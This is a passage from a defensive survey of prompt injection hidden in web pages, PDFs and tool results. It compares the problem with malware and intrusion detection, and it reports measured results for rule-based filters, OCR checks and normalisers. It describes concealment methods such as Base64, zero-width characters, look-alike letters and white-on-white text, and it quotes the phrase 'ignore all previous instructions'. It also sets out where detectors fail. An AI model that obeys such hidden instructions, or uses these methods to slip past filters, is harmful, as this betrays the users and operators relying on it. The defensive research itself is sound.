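Ball and colleagues defend the speed gap on practical grounds. If a filter were as powerful as the model, its owner could use the filter instead of the model, and someone would still have to check that the filter was trustworthy. This defence makes sense when the owner distrusts the model. In prompt injection, the owner may trust the model and distrust only the documents, so running a second copy of the model as a detector can still be useful, though it is expensive.

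Some evidence suggests that a second copy of the model would help. Across 15 models, Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged it in a separate detection test. The figure does not account for false alarms, and the attackers had not tuned their injections to fool both copies.

Later theorems also depend on what the filter is allowed to do. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers a wrapper that rewrites unsafe prompts and leaves safe ones unchanged. It assumes that prompts form a space without gaps, and that a small change in a prompt causes only a small change in the rewritten version. If prompts with a danger score below 1 are safe, the wrapper must leave prompts at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 unchanged. By the second assumption, it must also leave unchanged a prompt at exactly 1, which is on the boundary. The proof explicitly excludes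 systems that can reject a prompt. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) considers filters that can make only a limited number of statistical queries. In one of its examples, a reply mixes disclaimers with harmful content, and a filter that checks for refusal wording can misclassify it.

None of these proofs gives a failure rate for ordinary traffic. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, a filter exists that blocks all forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted text as rarely as desired. The filter passes only texts on a long enough list of common permitted ones, so someone has to know which texts belong on it. They also warn that good average accuracy offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the text. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who gets forbidden text through half the time, at least one use in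 2,000 fails, even if the filter makes no other errors.

### Refusing what the filter cannot read

A filter could block every page that contains Base64, invisible characters or an unsupported language. This would address many of the difficulties above, because uncertainty would lead to false alarms rather than missed attacks.

A policy against unreadable input does not stop an instruction in plain English. It also does not stop the hostile prompts in Ball's theorem, which look like innocent prompts and contain nothing obviously unreadable. Ball and colleagues note that a filter can reject these prompts only if it also rejects the innocent ones they resemble.

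A stricter version permits only approved forms of text. Glukhov and colleagues propose templates, such as a meeting request with blanks for the sender, date, time and topic. Designers can check a small set of templates in advance, and Ball's theorem does not apply to such a set because it assumes more varied innocent prompts. The blanks need separate handling, since a free-text "topic" could contain an instruction. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the method rejects many safe texts. If both the permitted inputs and the replies are fixed, a lookup table could replace the language model but would be far less useful.

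When attacks are rare, even the milder policy of refusing pages that the filter cannot fully read can block many innocent pages for each attack it stops. As an invented example, suppose that an agent's filter screens 1,000,000 pages, of which 100 contain a hidden instruction, 40 of them in a form the filter cannot read. Suppose also that 1% of the innocent pages contain something unreadable, such as an embedded image, a digital signature or a passage in an unfamiliar language. The filter stops the 40 attacks but also refuses 9,999 innocent pages, or about 250 for each attack stopped. The other 60 attacks pass unless another check catches them. Users who write in less common languages would also lose more of their content than other users.

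Cohen describes how refusals can accumulate in systems that track which files might carry an infection. Exact tracking is too slow, so the systems make cautious estimates, deny access to safe files, and become steadily less useful for sharing. Cohen concludes that they drift towards complete isolation. Amer and colleagues add that refusing harmless content can itself be dangerous, because the content may include a warning or a remedy. For example, a filter that rejects a product recall notice because of an odd string keeps the user from seeing the warning.

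A system can instead refuse actions. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop it. If a user has asked only for a café's opening hours, the monitor can block a command to turn on the sprinklers without determining why the agent issued it. The guarantee does not cover judging the meaning of an email the agent is allowed to send.

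*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a related guarantee, verified by the proof checker Isabelle, for agents that permanently lose the tools an injection could misuse as soon as they first read untrusted content. Under the theorem's conditions, the guarantee holds whatever the model does with the injection, and no detector has to recognise the instruction. It does not cover untrusted planners, tools whose replies depend on the call, or models that decide when to obey by inspecting a secret. Losing tools also makes an agent less useful. For example, an agent that loses its email tool after reading the café's page cannot send the opening hours to a friend.

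## What malware and intrusion detection learned about disguised code

Cohen proved that no virus checker can be perfect, but the proof gives no failure rate for the checkers people use. Researchers have measured such rates for decades, because writers of malware (viruses, worms and other hostile programs) have long disguised their code. The hostile program corresponds to a hidden instruction, the virus scanner to a detector, and the computer that runs the program to the agent. The comparison is imperfect because a processor follows fixed rules when it runs a program, while a model's response to a text varies.

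### Signatures and viruses that rewrite themselves

For many years most virus scanners relied on signatures. A signature is a sequence of bytes or instructions taken from a known virus, and the scanner flags any file that contains it. The method is fast, but it works only after someone has obtained the virus, and only on copies that contain the same sequence.

Virus authors therefore made each copy different. A polymorphic virus encrypts its main part and carries a short routine that decrypts it when the program runs. That routine has to stay unencrypted, so the virus varies it instead, for example by adding instructions that do nothing. A metamorphic virus rewrites its code each time it copies itself, swapping instructions for equivalent ones and changing their order. In text, a Base64 string resembles the encrypted virus, and a paraphrase such as "Give the plants some water" resembles the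 rewritten one.

Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, measured how well signatures coped. They took eight viruses that three commercial scanners all detected in their original form. Software then produced between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus by renaming variables, inserting useless code, reordering instructions or encoding parts of the program in hexadecimal. The variants were as harmful as the originals. For four of the viruses, the scanners missed these shares of the variants:

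| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 12% | 12% | 75% |
| Melissa | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Lucky2 | 85% | 100% | 53% |
| Yovp | 56% | 100% | 38% |

Christodorescu and Jha also worked out the scanners' signatures using only their detection results. Sophos used the whole text of the virus as its signature for Melissa, Lucky2 and Yovp, and it missed every variant. A long signature rarely matches an innocent file, but almost any change to the virus prevents a match. A short signature is not always more robust. Norton's signature for Lucky2 was a single line, and it still missed 85% of the variants. Reordering and hexadecimal encoding caused the most misses. A scanner can undo reordering by following the order in which the instructions run, but it has to decode an encoded part before comparing it with a signature.

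The test covered only eight viruses and did not measure false alarms, and Christodorescu and Jha warn against using it to rank the products. Even so, it exposed a gap in how laboratories certified scanners. To be certified, a scanner had to catch every virus on a list of those then spreading, and at least 90% of those found only in collections. A scanner could meet this standard and still miss simple variants of the same viruses.

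A benchmark of known prompt injections has the same weakness. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested fixed text patterns on 8,276 attack prompts from three benchmarks. The patterns caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle injections without override keywords.

Signatures can also cause false alarms in text that only discusses an attack. While Christodorescu and Jha were editing their paper, the antivirus software on one of their computers quarantined the file because it contained a table of virus signatures. A filter that searches for typical injection wording can likewise block an article about prompt injection.

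### Letting the program decode itself

An encrypted virus has to decrypt itself to run. A scanner can therefore run a suspect program in an emulator, which is a simulated computer, until the program has decrypted itself, then search the simulated memory for signatures. A sandbox is an isolated machine where the whole program can run while other software records what it does, such as which files it changes. Behaviour monitoring detects malware from these actions, largely regardless of what the code looks like.

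Running every program takes time and computing power, so researchers also tried static analysis, which means working out a program's behaviour by reading its code. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) tested an advanced static detector. It looked for any program that found the name of its own file and then copied that file, whichever instructions it used to do so. They rewrote three worms so that important values, such as memory addresses, were computed only when the program ran. The detector recognised all three original worms but none of the rewritten versions.

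They also tested four commercial scanners, which had likewise detected all three original worms. Kaspersky and Ikarus missed every rewritten worm, while McAfee and AntiVir missed one each. McAfee and AntiVir caught the others because their signatures included bytes from the worms' stored data, which the rewriting had not changed.

Moser and colleagues showed that a program can hide a value so that calculating it from the code is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. But the program calculates the value when it runs, and a monitor can observe it then. They therefore recommended running suspect code as a necessary addition to reading it.

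The disguise had few drawbacks for the worms' authors, since a disguised worm usually still works. When Moser and colleagues rewrote 774 ordinary Linux programs in the same way, only 11 crashed. The code grew by 237% on average, and programs that used the processor heavily ran about 50% slower, which matters little to an attacker using someone else's computer. An instruction to a model can become much less likely to work when it is disguised. The models in Graves's experiment seldom obeyed an invisible request unprompted.

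Malware authors also found ways around the sandbox. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) explains that malware often checks whether it is being observed and behaves harmlessly if it seems to be. The harmful part may also never start because the sandbox differs from the computer the malware targets.

### Packing and entropy tests

Packing means compressing or encrypting a program and attaching a routine that restores it when it runs. The simplest routines restore the entire program in memory before starting it, so a scanner that waits until then can read everything. More complex packers restore only a fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction, so the complete program is never in memory at once. A hidden instruction split across several pages is similarly difficult to detect with a filter that checks one page at a time.

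Compressed and encrypted data look nearly random, which gives scanners a way to look for packing without undoing it. They measure Shannon entropy, the average unpredictability of a character if one knows only how often each character occurs in the text:

H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the text made up of character c, and the sum covers each distinct character. A text that repeats one letter has an entropy of zero. If a text uses 64 characters equally often, its entropy is log₂(64) = 6 bits per character. For program files, scanners count bytes instead of characters. A byte has 256 possible values, so the maximum is 8 bits per byte.

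"Water the plants" has 16 characters. The letter "t" occurs three times, "a", "e" and the space twice each, and seven other characters once each. The entropy is therefore

(3/16) · log₂(16/3) + 3 · (2/16) · log₂(8) + 7 · (1/16) · log₂(16) = 0.45 + 1.13 + 1.75 = 3.33 bits per character.

The same calculation for the Base64 form gives a higher result:

| Text | Length | Entropy per character | Maximum at this length |
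|---|---|---|---|
| `Water the plants` | 16 | 3.33 bits | 4.00 bits |
| `V2F0ZXIgdGhlIHBsYW50cw==` | 24 | 4.33 bits | 4.58 bits |

Part of the difference comes from length alone. A text of 20 characters can contain at most 20 different ones, so its entropy cannot exceed log₂(20) = 4.32 bits per character, even if it is random. A long passage of ordinary English typically has between 4 and 4.5 bits per character, and the short Base64 string falls within that range. A filter that flagged everything above 4.5 bits could never flag a string of 22 characters or fewer, while one with a lower threshold would flag long passages of English. A filter could instead compare each string only with others of the same length, but a harmless order number made up of 20 different characters would still have the maximum entropy for its length.

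Entropy tests also miss disguises that do not look random. "Kastele kasvit" has the letter frequencies of ordinary Finnish, and the sentences that hide an acrostic have the letter frequencies of ordinary text. Malware authors can also lower the entropy of a packed file. Aghakhani and colleagues note that the Zeus family did this by inserting selected bytes.

A more basic problem is that harmless programs are packed too. Software companies pack programs to protect their code from copying, and game makers to prevent cheating. In samples that a security company collected from its customers over three years, Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in about 75% of malicious programs and, in the worst case, 50% of harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one program in 100 is malicious and a detector flags every packed program. At these rates, among 10,000 programs it would flag 75 of the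 100 malicious ones and 4,950 of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 66 false alarms for each correct one.

### Classifiers that learned to recognise packing

Trained classifiers were meant to recognise new malware without a signature. They learn from thousands of labelled programs which features, such as particular byte sequences or file sizes, indicate malware. But a classifier can also learn a feature that only happens to correlate with malware in its training data. Aghakhani and colleagues studied whether packing was such a feature.

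The study's dataset contained 50,724 Windows programs, of which 33,681 were malicious and packed, 12,647 harmless and packed, and 4,396 harmless and unpacked. The researchers also ran the collection through nine widely used packers and one of their own, which produced another 341,444 files. The classifiers used 56,543 features, all of which could be extracted without running the program.

In one experiment, all the malicious programs in the training data were packed and none of the harmless ones were. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.6% of new harmless programs that were unpacked, but 23.4% of those that were packed. Another experiment used four packers only for harmless training programs and the other five only for malicious ones, then swapped the two groups for the test. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.6%, depending on how the packers were divided, compared with 50% for random guessing.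 The classifier had learned to tell packers apart and to treat certain packers as a sign of malice.

Better training data reduced false alarms. When the harmless training programs included none packed by the nine packers, the classifier wrongly flagged 99.8% of harmless packed programs. When all the harmless training programs were packed, with the packers evenly represented, the rate fell to 16%. Packing evidently leaves some traces of the original program intact, such as the headers of archives stored inside it. These traces helped the classifier sort the files in this collection, but they do not show what a program does.

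The improvement often failed to carry over to unfamiliar packers. Aghakhani and colleagues trained classifiers on eight of nine packers and tested each on the one left out. For six packers, the classifier wrongly flagged between 5% and 17% of harmless programs, but for the other three it flagged 44%, 47% and 83%. A classifier trained on all nine missed about 42% of the packed malware that the security companies had collected in the field. On programs packed with the researchers' own packer, which encrypts the entire program, the classifier still scored 73%, mainly because the harmless files in the collection were larger. After the researchers removed file size and entropy and reselected the other features using a balanced sample, it scored 50%, no better than guessing.

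Commercial products also misclassified many packed programs. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs per packer to six products advertised as using machine learning on static features. Depending on the product and packer, the products flagged 67% to 92% of the harmless programs and missed 9% to 34% of the malicious ones. Researchers often use the verdicts of such products to label training data, so new classifiers can learn the same mistakes.

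The same could happen to a classifier for injected instructions. If its training data contains Base64 or invisible characters only in attacks, it may learn to treat these encodings as signs of an attack. It may then block innocent files that use them and miss attacks in an unfamiliar encoding. The swapped-packer experiment suggests testing for this by swapping the encodings of the attacks and the innocent texts. A detector that recognises meaning should do about as well after the swap as before.

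Munirathinam found that one of his prompt injection detectors failed to generalise. It looks for abrupt changes in writing style within a text, an idea taken from forensic linguistics. It scored perfectly on a benchmark of artificial examples released with the paper, but in a fresh set of 50 business documents it missed all 30 that contained injections.

Aghakhani and colleagues also tested malware altered to fool a particular classifier. They started with 2,494 malicious programs that the classifier had caught, added content typical of harmless software without changing what the programs did, and got 2,483 past it. Munirathinam reports a much smaller test of a detector that uses a method from DNA sequence comparison. The detector caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none of 20 once the attacker knew which word substitutions it recognised.

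### When the monitor and the target read different things

*Testing Defensive Systems*, a 2005 talk by Rubin, Christodorescu and colleagues, treats tests of virus scanners and of network monitors as one problem. Both kinds of test start with a known attack and a set of transformations, and check whether the defence detects every version. Because network monitors read copies of traffic on its way to other computers, they also have to predict how those computers will interpret it.

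Data crosses a network in packets, which can arrive late, twice or broken into fragments, and the receiving computer puts them back together. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed that a monitor fails when it reassembles packets differently from the machine it protects. Suppose a monitor searches for the word "water", which arrives one letter at a time. If the monitor accepts an extra packet that the target discards, it may read "waxter" while the target reads "water", which Ptacek and Newsham call insertion. If the monitor discards a packet that the target accepts, it may read "wter", which they call evasion. A stricter monitor is less open to insertion but more open to evasion, so a monitor needs to be exactly as strict as the target.

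It is hard to work out from network traffic what a target will read, because operating systems reassemble packet fragments differently. When two fragments overlapped but contained different data, Windows NT always kept the older data, while Linux sometimes used the newer. A monitor that sees only the packets cannot determine which version the target will read.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular monitoring systems, varying how they sent traffic in up to 27 ways. All four detected a well-known attack on web servers in ordinary packets but missed it when the packets were fragmented. One could reassemble fragments but did not detect the attack in the result.

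File scanners can make the same mistake. Aghakhani and colleagues cite a study by Jana and Shmatikov that found 45 ways past 36 malware scanners by exploiting how the scanners processed files. The PDFs that Liu and Ming tested pose a similar problem, because their extracted text differs from the displayed page. If a filter strips the comments from a web page before checking it, but the agent reads the full source, the filter will miss an instruction in a comment. An attacker can also influence the filter's verdict through comments that the filter reads but the agent never receives. It is safest for the filter to check exactly the text that the model will receive, after all conversion.

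Two more of Ptacek and Newsham's warnings apply to agents. The first is that a passive monitor "fails open", meaning traffic keeps flowing if the monitor crashes or falls behind, so an attacker may only need to overload it. A filter for an agent has the same flaw if the agent reads the page anyway when the check takes too long. The second is that when a monitor automatically blocks the apparent source of an attack, an attacker can forge traffic from an important address and make the organisation cut off its own access. Similarly, anyone who can comment on a café's page could add an obvious injection so that a filter blocks the entire page.

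### Traffic normalisation and its costs

If a monitor cannot predict how the target will interpret ambiguous traffic, a device in front of both can remove the ambiguity. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, call this device a traffic normaliser. For example, if two copies of a fragment differ, the normaliser can replace the later one with the earlier one, so that the monitor and the target receive the same data and can interpret it in only one way. Handley and colleagues identified more than 70 corrections of this kind.

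They also considered having the monitor follow every possible reading, which works if there are only a few. In their example, each of four letters has two possible values, which gives 16 words, including "root", "nice" and "rice". Twenty such letters would give 1,048,576 readings. A text filter that tries every combination of possible decodings can face the same kind of growth. Another option is to put a detector on each computer, where it can see how that computer reads the traffic, but this is harder to manage and loses the low cost of watching a whole site from a few points.

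Normalisation has its own costs:

- **Damage to legitimate traffic.** Every packet carries a limit on how many network devices may forward it. A normaliser can raise a low limit to make sure that the packet reaches the target, but this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic program that depends on low limits.
- **Memory.** The normaliser has to store incomplete data until the rest arrives, and an attacker can try to fill its memory. It can protect the site by shutting down connections when memory runs short, but some of those may be legitimate.
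- **Restarts.** A normaliser that restarts has no record of the connections already in progress. One earlier design ended them all.
- **Speed.** All traffic has to pass through the device. The prototype handled 100,000 packets a second in memory, and Handley and colleagues estimated that a faster version could keep up with a 100-megabit connection, with capacity to spare.

Flagging ambiguous traffic as suspicious would often cause false alarms, because real networks carry a lot of strange but harmless traffic.

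A text normaliser needs to pass the normalised version to the target, as the original design does. If a filter removes invisible characters from its own copy of an email but passes the original to the agent, the two still read different texts. Text is also harder to normalise than network traffic, because published standards define packets but none lists everything a language model can decode, so nobody can draw up a complete list of corrections.

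### Running a program and running a text

A defender could use the sandbox method by giving a web page to a second copy of the agent, equipped with fake tools, and watching whether it tries to do something the user did not request. As with an emulator, the target would do the decoding, so the defender would not need a decoder.

Testing a suspected instruction on a model would provide weaker evidence than running malware in a sandbox. A program normally does the same thing each time it runs on the same machine with the same input, but a model usually chooses its words partly at random. Its response also depends on the user's request, the earlier conversation and the available tools, and a different version of the model may respond differently. An injected instruction can therefore pass a trial by chance, whereas malware has to check its surroundings to stay inactive in a sandbox.

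Suppose an agent obeys an instruction 5% of the time it reads it, independently each time. A defender who runs one trial will miss the instruction 95% of the time, and one who runs 20 trials will still miss it 36% of the time. The defender needs 59 trials to bring the miss rate below 5%. An attacker who sends the instruction to 1,000 such agents can expect about 50 to obey.

Repeating the trial does not help if its context differs from the real one. The same line can be an attack or part of the task, so the trial has to include the user's request, and the defender has to decide whether the resulting action fits it. Malware analysts face a milder version of this problem: copying files is normal for a backup program but suspicious for an email attachment. Monitoring the real agent's actions removes the need to predict its response, but the defender still has to check those actions against the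 user's request.

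## Experiments on rule-based filters

A rule-based filter uses fixed patterns and transformations, with no learned parameters. It is fast, and its owner can trace every verdict to a rule. But a disguise that breaks the pattern gets past the filter, so designers add steps that undo common disguises before the filter searches the text. Researchers have tested four such steps: removing invisible characters, normalising look-alike characters, decoding recognised encodings, and comparing what a page displays with the text extracted from it.

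Suppose a café's page contains "Water the plants" in Base64, in white type on a white background. The author has also put a zero-width space, which is an invisible character, after the string's second character, and has replaced its only "c" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. The four steps recover the sentence like this:

| Step | Text after the step | What the filter learns |
|---|---|---|
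| Extract the text | 25 characters, two of them out of place | A search for "water" finds nothing |
| Remove invisible characters | 24 characters, one of them Cyrillic | The string contained a zero-width space |
| Normalise look-alikes | `V2F0ZXIgdGhlIHBsYW50cw==` | One letter came from another alphabet |
| Decode and scan again | Water the plants | The text contains a command |
| Compare with the display | Water the plants | The page shows nothing at this spot |

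The order matters if the decoder is strict, because it would reject the extracted string for containing the zero-width space and the Cyrillic letter, which are not in the Base64 alphabet. Each finding alone could have an innocent explanation, but few innocent pages contain invisible text that decodes to a command.

### Removing invisible characters

A filter can handle invisible characters in four steps:

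1. Look up each character of the text in a list of invisible ones.
2. Keep it if it belongs to a valid sequence in its script or in an emoji.
3. Otherwise delete it, and record where it stood.
4. Scan the remaining text again.

The last step is necessary because deleting invisible characters can either destroy an instruction or restore it. Deletion destroys an instruction that consists entirely of invisible characters, as in Graves's experiment. But when they only separate the letters of an ordinary sentence such as "Water the plants", deletion restores the sentence so that a simple pattern can match it.

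Listing the invisible characters that a filter should look for is difficult. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* tested the 235 Unicode characters in the two categories most likely to be invisible. Of these, 130 had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file, but some of the 130 can show up in other programs.

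Deleting zero-width characters works very well in simple cases. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, studied detectors of AI-written text, which have a different purpose from injection detectors but need the same clean-up. Zero-width characters had made the documents almost unrecognisable to software, and cleaning restored 97% of them exactly. It also prevented most false alarms from one detector, which wrongly flagged 98.5% of human-written documents containing zero-width characters before the clean-up and only 1% after it.

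Step 2 exists because many invisible characters have legitimate uses. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that the zero-width joiner makes neighbouring characters combine, while the zero-width non-joiner keeps apart two characters that would otherwise join. The first word of Sri Lanka's Sinhala name contains a joiner and looks wrong without it. The emoji for a woman farmer is a woman, a joiner and a sheaf of rice, so a filter that deletes all joiners splits it into two emoji. The emoji flag of Scotland is a black flag followed by invisible copies of the letters "gbsct" and an end marker. A filter can allow that exact sequence and still delete a longer run of the same invisible letters.

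Languages written from right to left pose a different problem. Arabic and Hebrew text often contains English names or numbers, and Unicode provides invisible control characters that set the display order. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a request to send money to an account that appears on screen as 1234 but is stored as a control character followed by 4321. If a filter deletes the control character, the model reads 4321, a number the person never saw. Boucher and colleagues recommend applying Unicode's ordering rules instead, so that the stored order matches the display.

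### Normalising look-alike characters

A filter normalises look-alike characters by first converting the text to a standard Unicode form, which turns variants such as full-width letters into plain ones. It then replaces each character listed in a lookup table with the Latin letter it resembles, and scans both the result and the original text.

A bigger table is not necessarily better. Shill and Nandi compared a table of 47 look-alikes, mostly Cyrillic and Greek, with the Unicode Consortium's full list, which has 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin characters:

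| | Table of 47 | Full Unicode list |
|---|---|---|
| Planted look-alikes removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Clean documents altered | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors (of nine) with more false alarms on clean text | 0 | 4 |

Although the full list removed more look-alikes, it did not restore the detectors' performance any better than the small table did. The full list maps many characters to the same letter, so it turns a look-alike of capital "I" into a lowercase "l". This is a serious error in Base64, where one wrong letter changes the decoded text. If the café's string had a look-alike in place of its first capital "I", the full list would produce a string that decodes to "Watey`the plants", and a search for "water" would miss it. The small table, however, lacked one Cyrillic look-alike of capital "I", so Shill and Nandi could restore only 31% of the altered documents exactly, although nearly all the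 rest were readable.

Converting text to the standard Unicode form can also change the meaning of innocent text, such as by turning 10² into 102. Mapping Cyrillic letters to Latin ones would garble a page in Russian. A filter can reduce the damage by acting only on words that mix alphabets, but it would still act on normal words such as "α-helix" in biology. Scanning a normalised copy as well as the original, and leaving the original unchanged, is therefore safer. A traffic normaliser, by contrast, passes on only its corrected version.

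### Decoding and scanning again

Decode-and-rescan works like the emulators that let an encrypted virus unpack itself, except that the filter needs its own decoder for each encoding:

1. Search for strings that fit a known encoding, such as long runs of Base64 characters.
2. Decode each one, and keep the result if it is mostly readable text.
3. Repeat the first two steps on the result, up to a fixed number of layers.
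4. Run the patterns on the original and on everything decoded.

The fixed limit on decoding layers stops an attacker from tying up the filter with deeply nested encodings. Seven decoders applied in up to three layers already give 399 possible sequences. Some encodings also have no recognisable signs. ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turns "Water the plants" into "Jngre gur cynagf", and a filter can detect this only by trying ROT13 on the whole text.

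*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) puts such a step before a small trained classifier that screens users' prompts for harmful requests. The step decodes Base64 and labels the result "DECODED". With this step, the system caught every Base64 prompt in the test at its default setting. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the classifier cannot detect these prompts effectively without decoding, because encoded text resembles harmless text in the numerical form the classifier uses. Decoding and the system's other preparatory checks together take less than a tenth of a millisecond.

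Their published test for Base64 is very loose. It matches any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, including the first four letters of "Water", which decode to "Y", an unreadable byte and "^". A stricter test would require a longer string and readable output, but it would miss short messages.

The presence of Base64 is weak evidence of hidden instructions, because many ordinary messages contain it. Email programs convert photos and PDFs to Base64 before sending them, so a filter that flags long Base64 strings in the raw message will flag every attached photo. A better filter first separates and decodes the attachments, then scans text files as text, sends PDFs to a PDF extractor and leaves photos to whatever checks images. Web pages also embed small images in Base64, and signed messages contain encoded signatures that don't decode to readable text.

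### Comparing the display with the text

Unlike the first three mechanisms, comparing the displayed page with its text does not require a list of tricks, because it detects the result that the tricks have in common.

In 2021, before language model agents were common, Boucher and colleagues tested a defence against attacks that make language software fail, for example by ruining a translation with characters that readers cannot see. The defence drew each input as an image and gave the translation model only the text that optical character recognition (OCR) read from it. In tests on 500 altered sentences for each technique, it stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion characters, and most of those that used look-alike characters. OCR sometimes misread ordinary text too, which lowered the translation score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%. Boucher and colleagues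 acknowledge that this loss and the extra computing may be unacceptable in some applications.

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, uses OCR to flag hidden text instead of replacing the input. For each block of text in a PDF or web page, the program does the following:

1. Compare the block with ten typical phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "give a positive review". If nothing is similar, go on to the next block.
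2. Find the smallest area of the page that contains the block, and draw it as an image.
3. Read the image with OCR.
4. List the words that are in the block but not in the OCR result.
5. Report any suspicious phrase that overlaps with these missing words.

PhantomLint is not purely rule-based, because its first step uses a small trained model to judge similarity. It flags suspicious phrases only if they are also hidden, which reduces false alarms on articles that openly quote an injection. Running OCR only on suspicious blocks also saves time. Because OCR could read almost-white text on a white background that people cannot see, the program blurs low-contrast areas before running it.

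Murray made 26 test documents covering nine ways of hiding text, and PhantomLint detected the hidden prompt in all of them. It also detected all 113 hidden prompts in a collection of real CVs, papers and web pages, and raised no alarm on six documents with visible prompts. Among 3,257 papers from ICML, a machine learning conference, it raised three alarms, all false, for a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. OCR errors caused all three, two in text with non-English letters and one in very small print.

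PhantomLint's perfect detection rate applies to familiar wording. Murray took 17 of the real documents from an earlier report and found the others by searching the web for known injection phrases, some of which are also on the program's list. "Water the plants" resembles none of the ten phrases, so PhantomLint would probably skip it at the first step, however well the author had hidden it. Without that step, the program would catch it but would also report every other hidden text. PhantomLint is also slow. It took 68 seconds per paper on a laptop, or nearly 62 hours in all, which may suit a conference but not an agent that opens dozens of pages while its user waits.

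Much hidden text is legitimate. Web designers write alternative text that describes images to blind visitors, and labels that only screen readers announce. Many pages begin with an off-screen link that reads "Skip to content", a command that most visitors never see. A filter that treats all text missing from the screen as an attack would flag these pages, and one that deletes such text would remove the image descriptions.

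### Checking what the model receives

In September 2026 Adrian Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions planted in it. As Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, reports, an extractor then turned the page into text for an AI system:

| Where the instruction was | Visible on the page | In the extracted text |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | No | No |
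| Block that the page's style settings hide | No | Yes |
| White text on white | No | Yes |
| Alternative text of an image | No | No |
| One-pixel element | No | Yes |
| Note addressed to AI assistants | Yes | Yes |

The extractor ignored style settings, so it kept all the page text, including the text those settings hid. It dropped the comment and the alternative text because web pages store these separately from ordinary text. Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, once through an agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the system answered the question, listed the four surviving instructions as untrusted and obeyed none of them.

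A filter that reads a screenshot of this page would find one instruction and miss three others that reach the model. A filter that reads the full source would find all six, including two that don't reach the model. Only a filter that reads the extractor's output would check exactly the four that do. These counts apply to one extractor, and another might keep the alternative text, so the filter has to run on the output of the extractor in use. PhantomLint, as Murray describes it, collects only ordinary page text, so it would not check a comment even if the agent read the full source.

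The display comparison still needs the original page, so a complete filter runs it during extraction and then scans the final text for commands.

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how far two kinds of clean-up reduce attacks on systems that retrieve web pages to answer questions. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media and counted an attack as successful when the model followed the planted instruction. One clean-up step removed hidden and off-screen elements and risky attributes from the HTML, and the other normalised Unicode. A third defence made the model support each sentence of its answer with a citation. The attack success rates were:

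| Where the instruction was | No defence | HTML clean-up | Unicode normalisation | All three defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alternative text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Screen-reader labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

Each clean-up step helped almost only against the type of obfuscation it targeted, and neither helped much against instructions hidden in screen-reader labels. HTML clean-up added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and Unicode normalisation added five. Together they reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. The models tested were fairly small or old, the largest being Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, so newer models may follow such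 instructions less often even without these steps.

### An audited filter for tool connections

The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting language models to tools. A model that uses it reads tool descriptions and tool results, and either can contain an injection. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, a defence they had developed. They examined its recorded decisions on 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were attacks and 1,521 were innocent.

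CASCADE's rule engine combines several of the steps described above. It converts text to a standard Unicode form, maps Cyrillic and other look-alikes to Latin letters, and turns digits that stand for letters back into letters. Seven decoders handle Base64, ROT13, percent-encoding (used in web addresses), HTML entities, Unicode escapes, and octal and hexadecimal codes. The engine then produces four versions of the text: the original, a normalised version, one with repeated characters compressed, and one in lowercase. Keeping several versions is useful because a change that undoes one disguise can corrupt text hidden by another. Lowercasing, for example, helps match "WATER" but destroys a Base64 string.

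The engine checks 93 patterns against each of the four views, for a total of 372 checks. The patterns cover seven categories, including direct and indirect injections, tool misuse and data theft. Another 50 terms contribute to a risk score from 0 to 100, while words typical of ordinary work, such as "debug" and "explain", suppress weak signals. The engine flags a text if it detects a type of injection or if the score exceeds 50. The median processing time was 0.63 milliseconds per text.

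The engine alone detected 61.05% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 6.05% of the innocent texts. Even this detection rate was inflated, because about two thirds of the 5,000 records consisted of a text inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate a tool's output. The four wrappers used for attacks contained suspicious wording, such as "hidden instruction", while the wrapper for innocent texts was neutral. A rule that checked only the wrapper would have caught 72.84% of all attacks with no false alarms, outperforming the engine's 93 patterns. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the engine's detection rate fell to 43.48%, with about the same false alarm rate.

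One of the wrappers contained the word "ignore" in percent-encoding. The engine can decode percent-encoding, but it flagged only 449 of the 826 attacks in this wrapper. Decoding helps only if the decoded text matches a pattern, and a single "ignore" may not be enough to match one.

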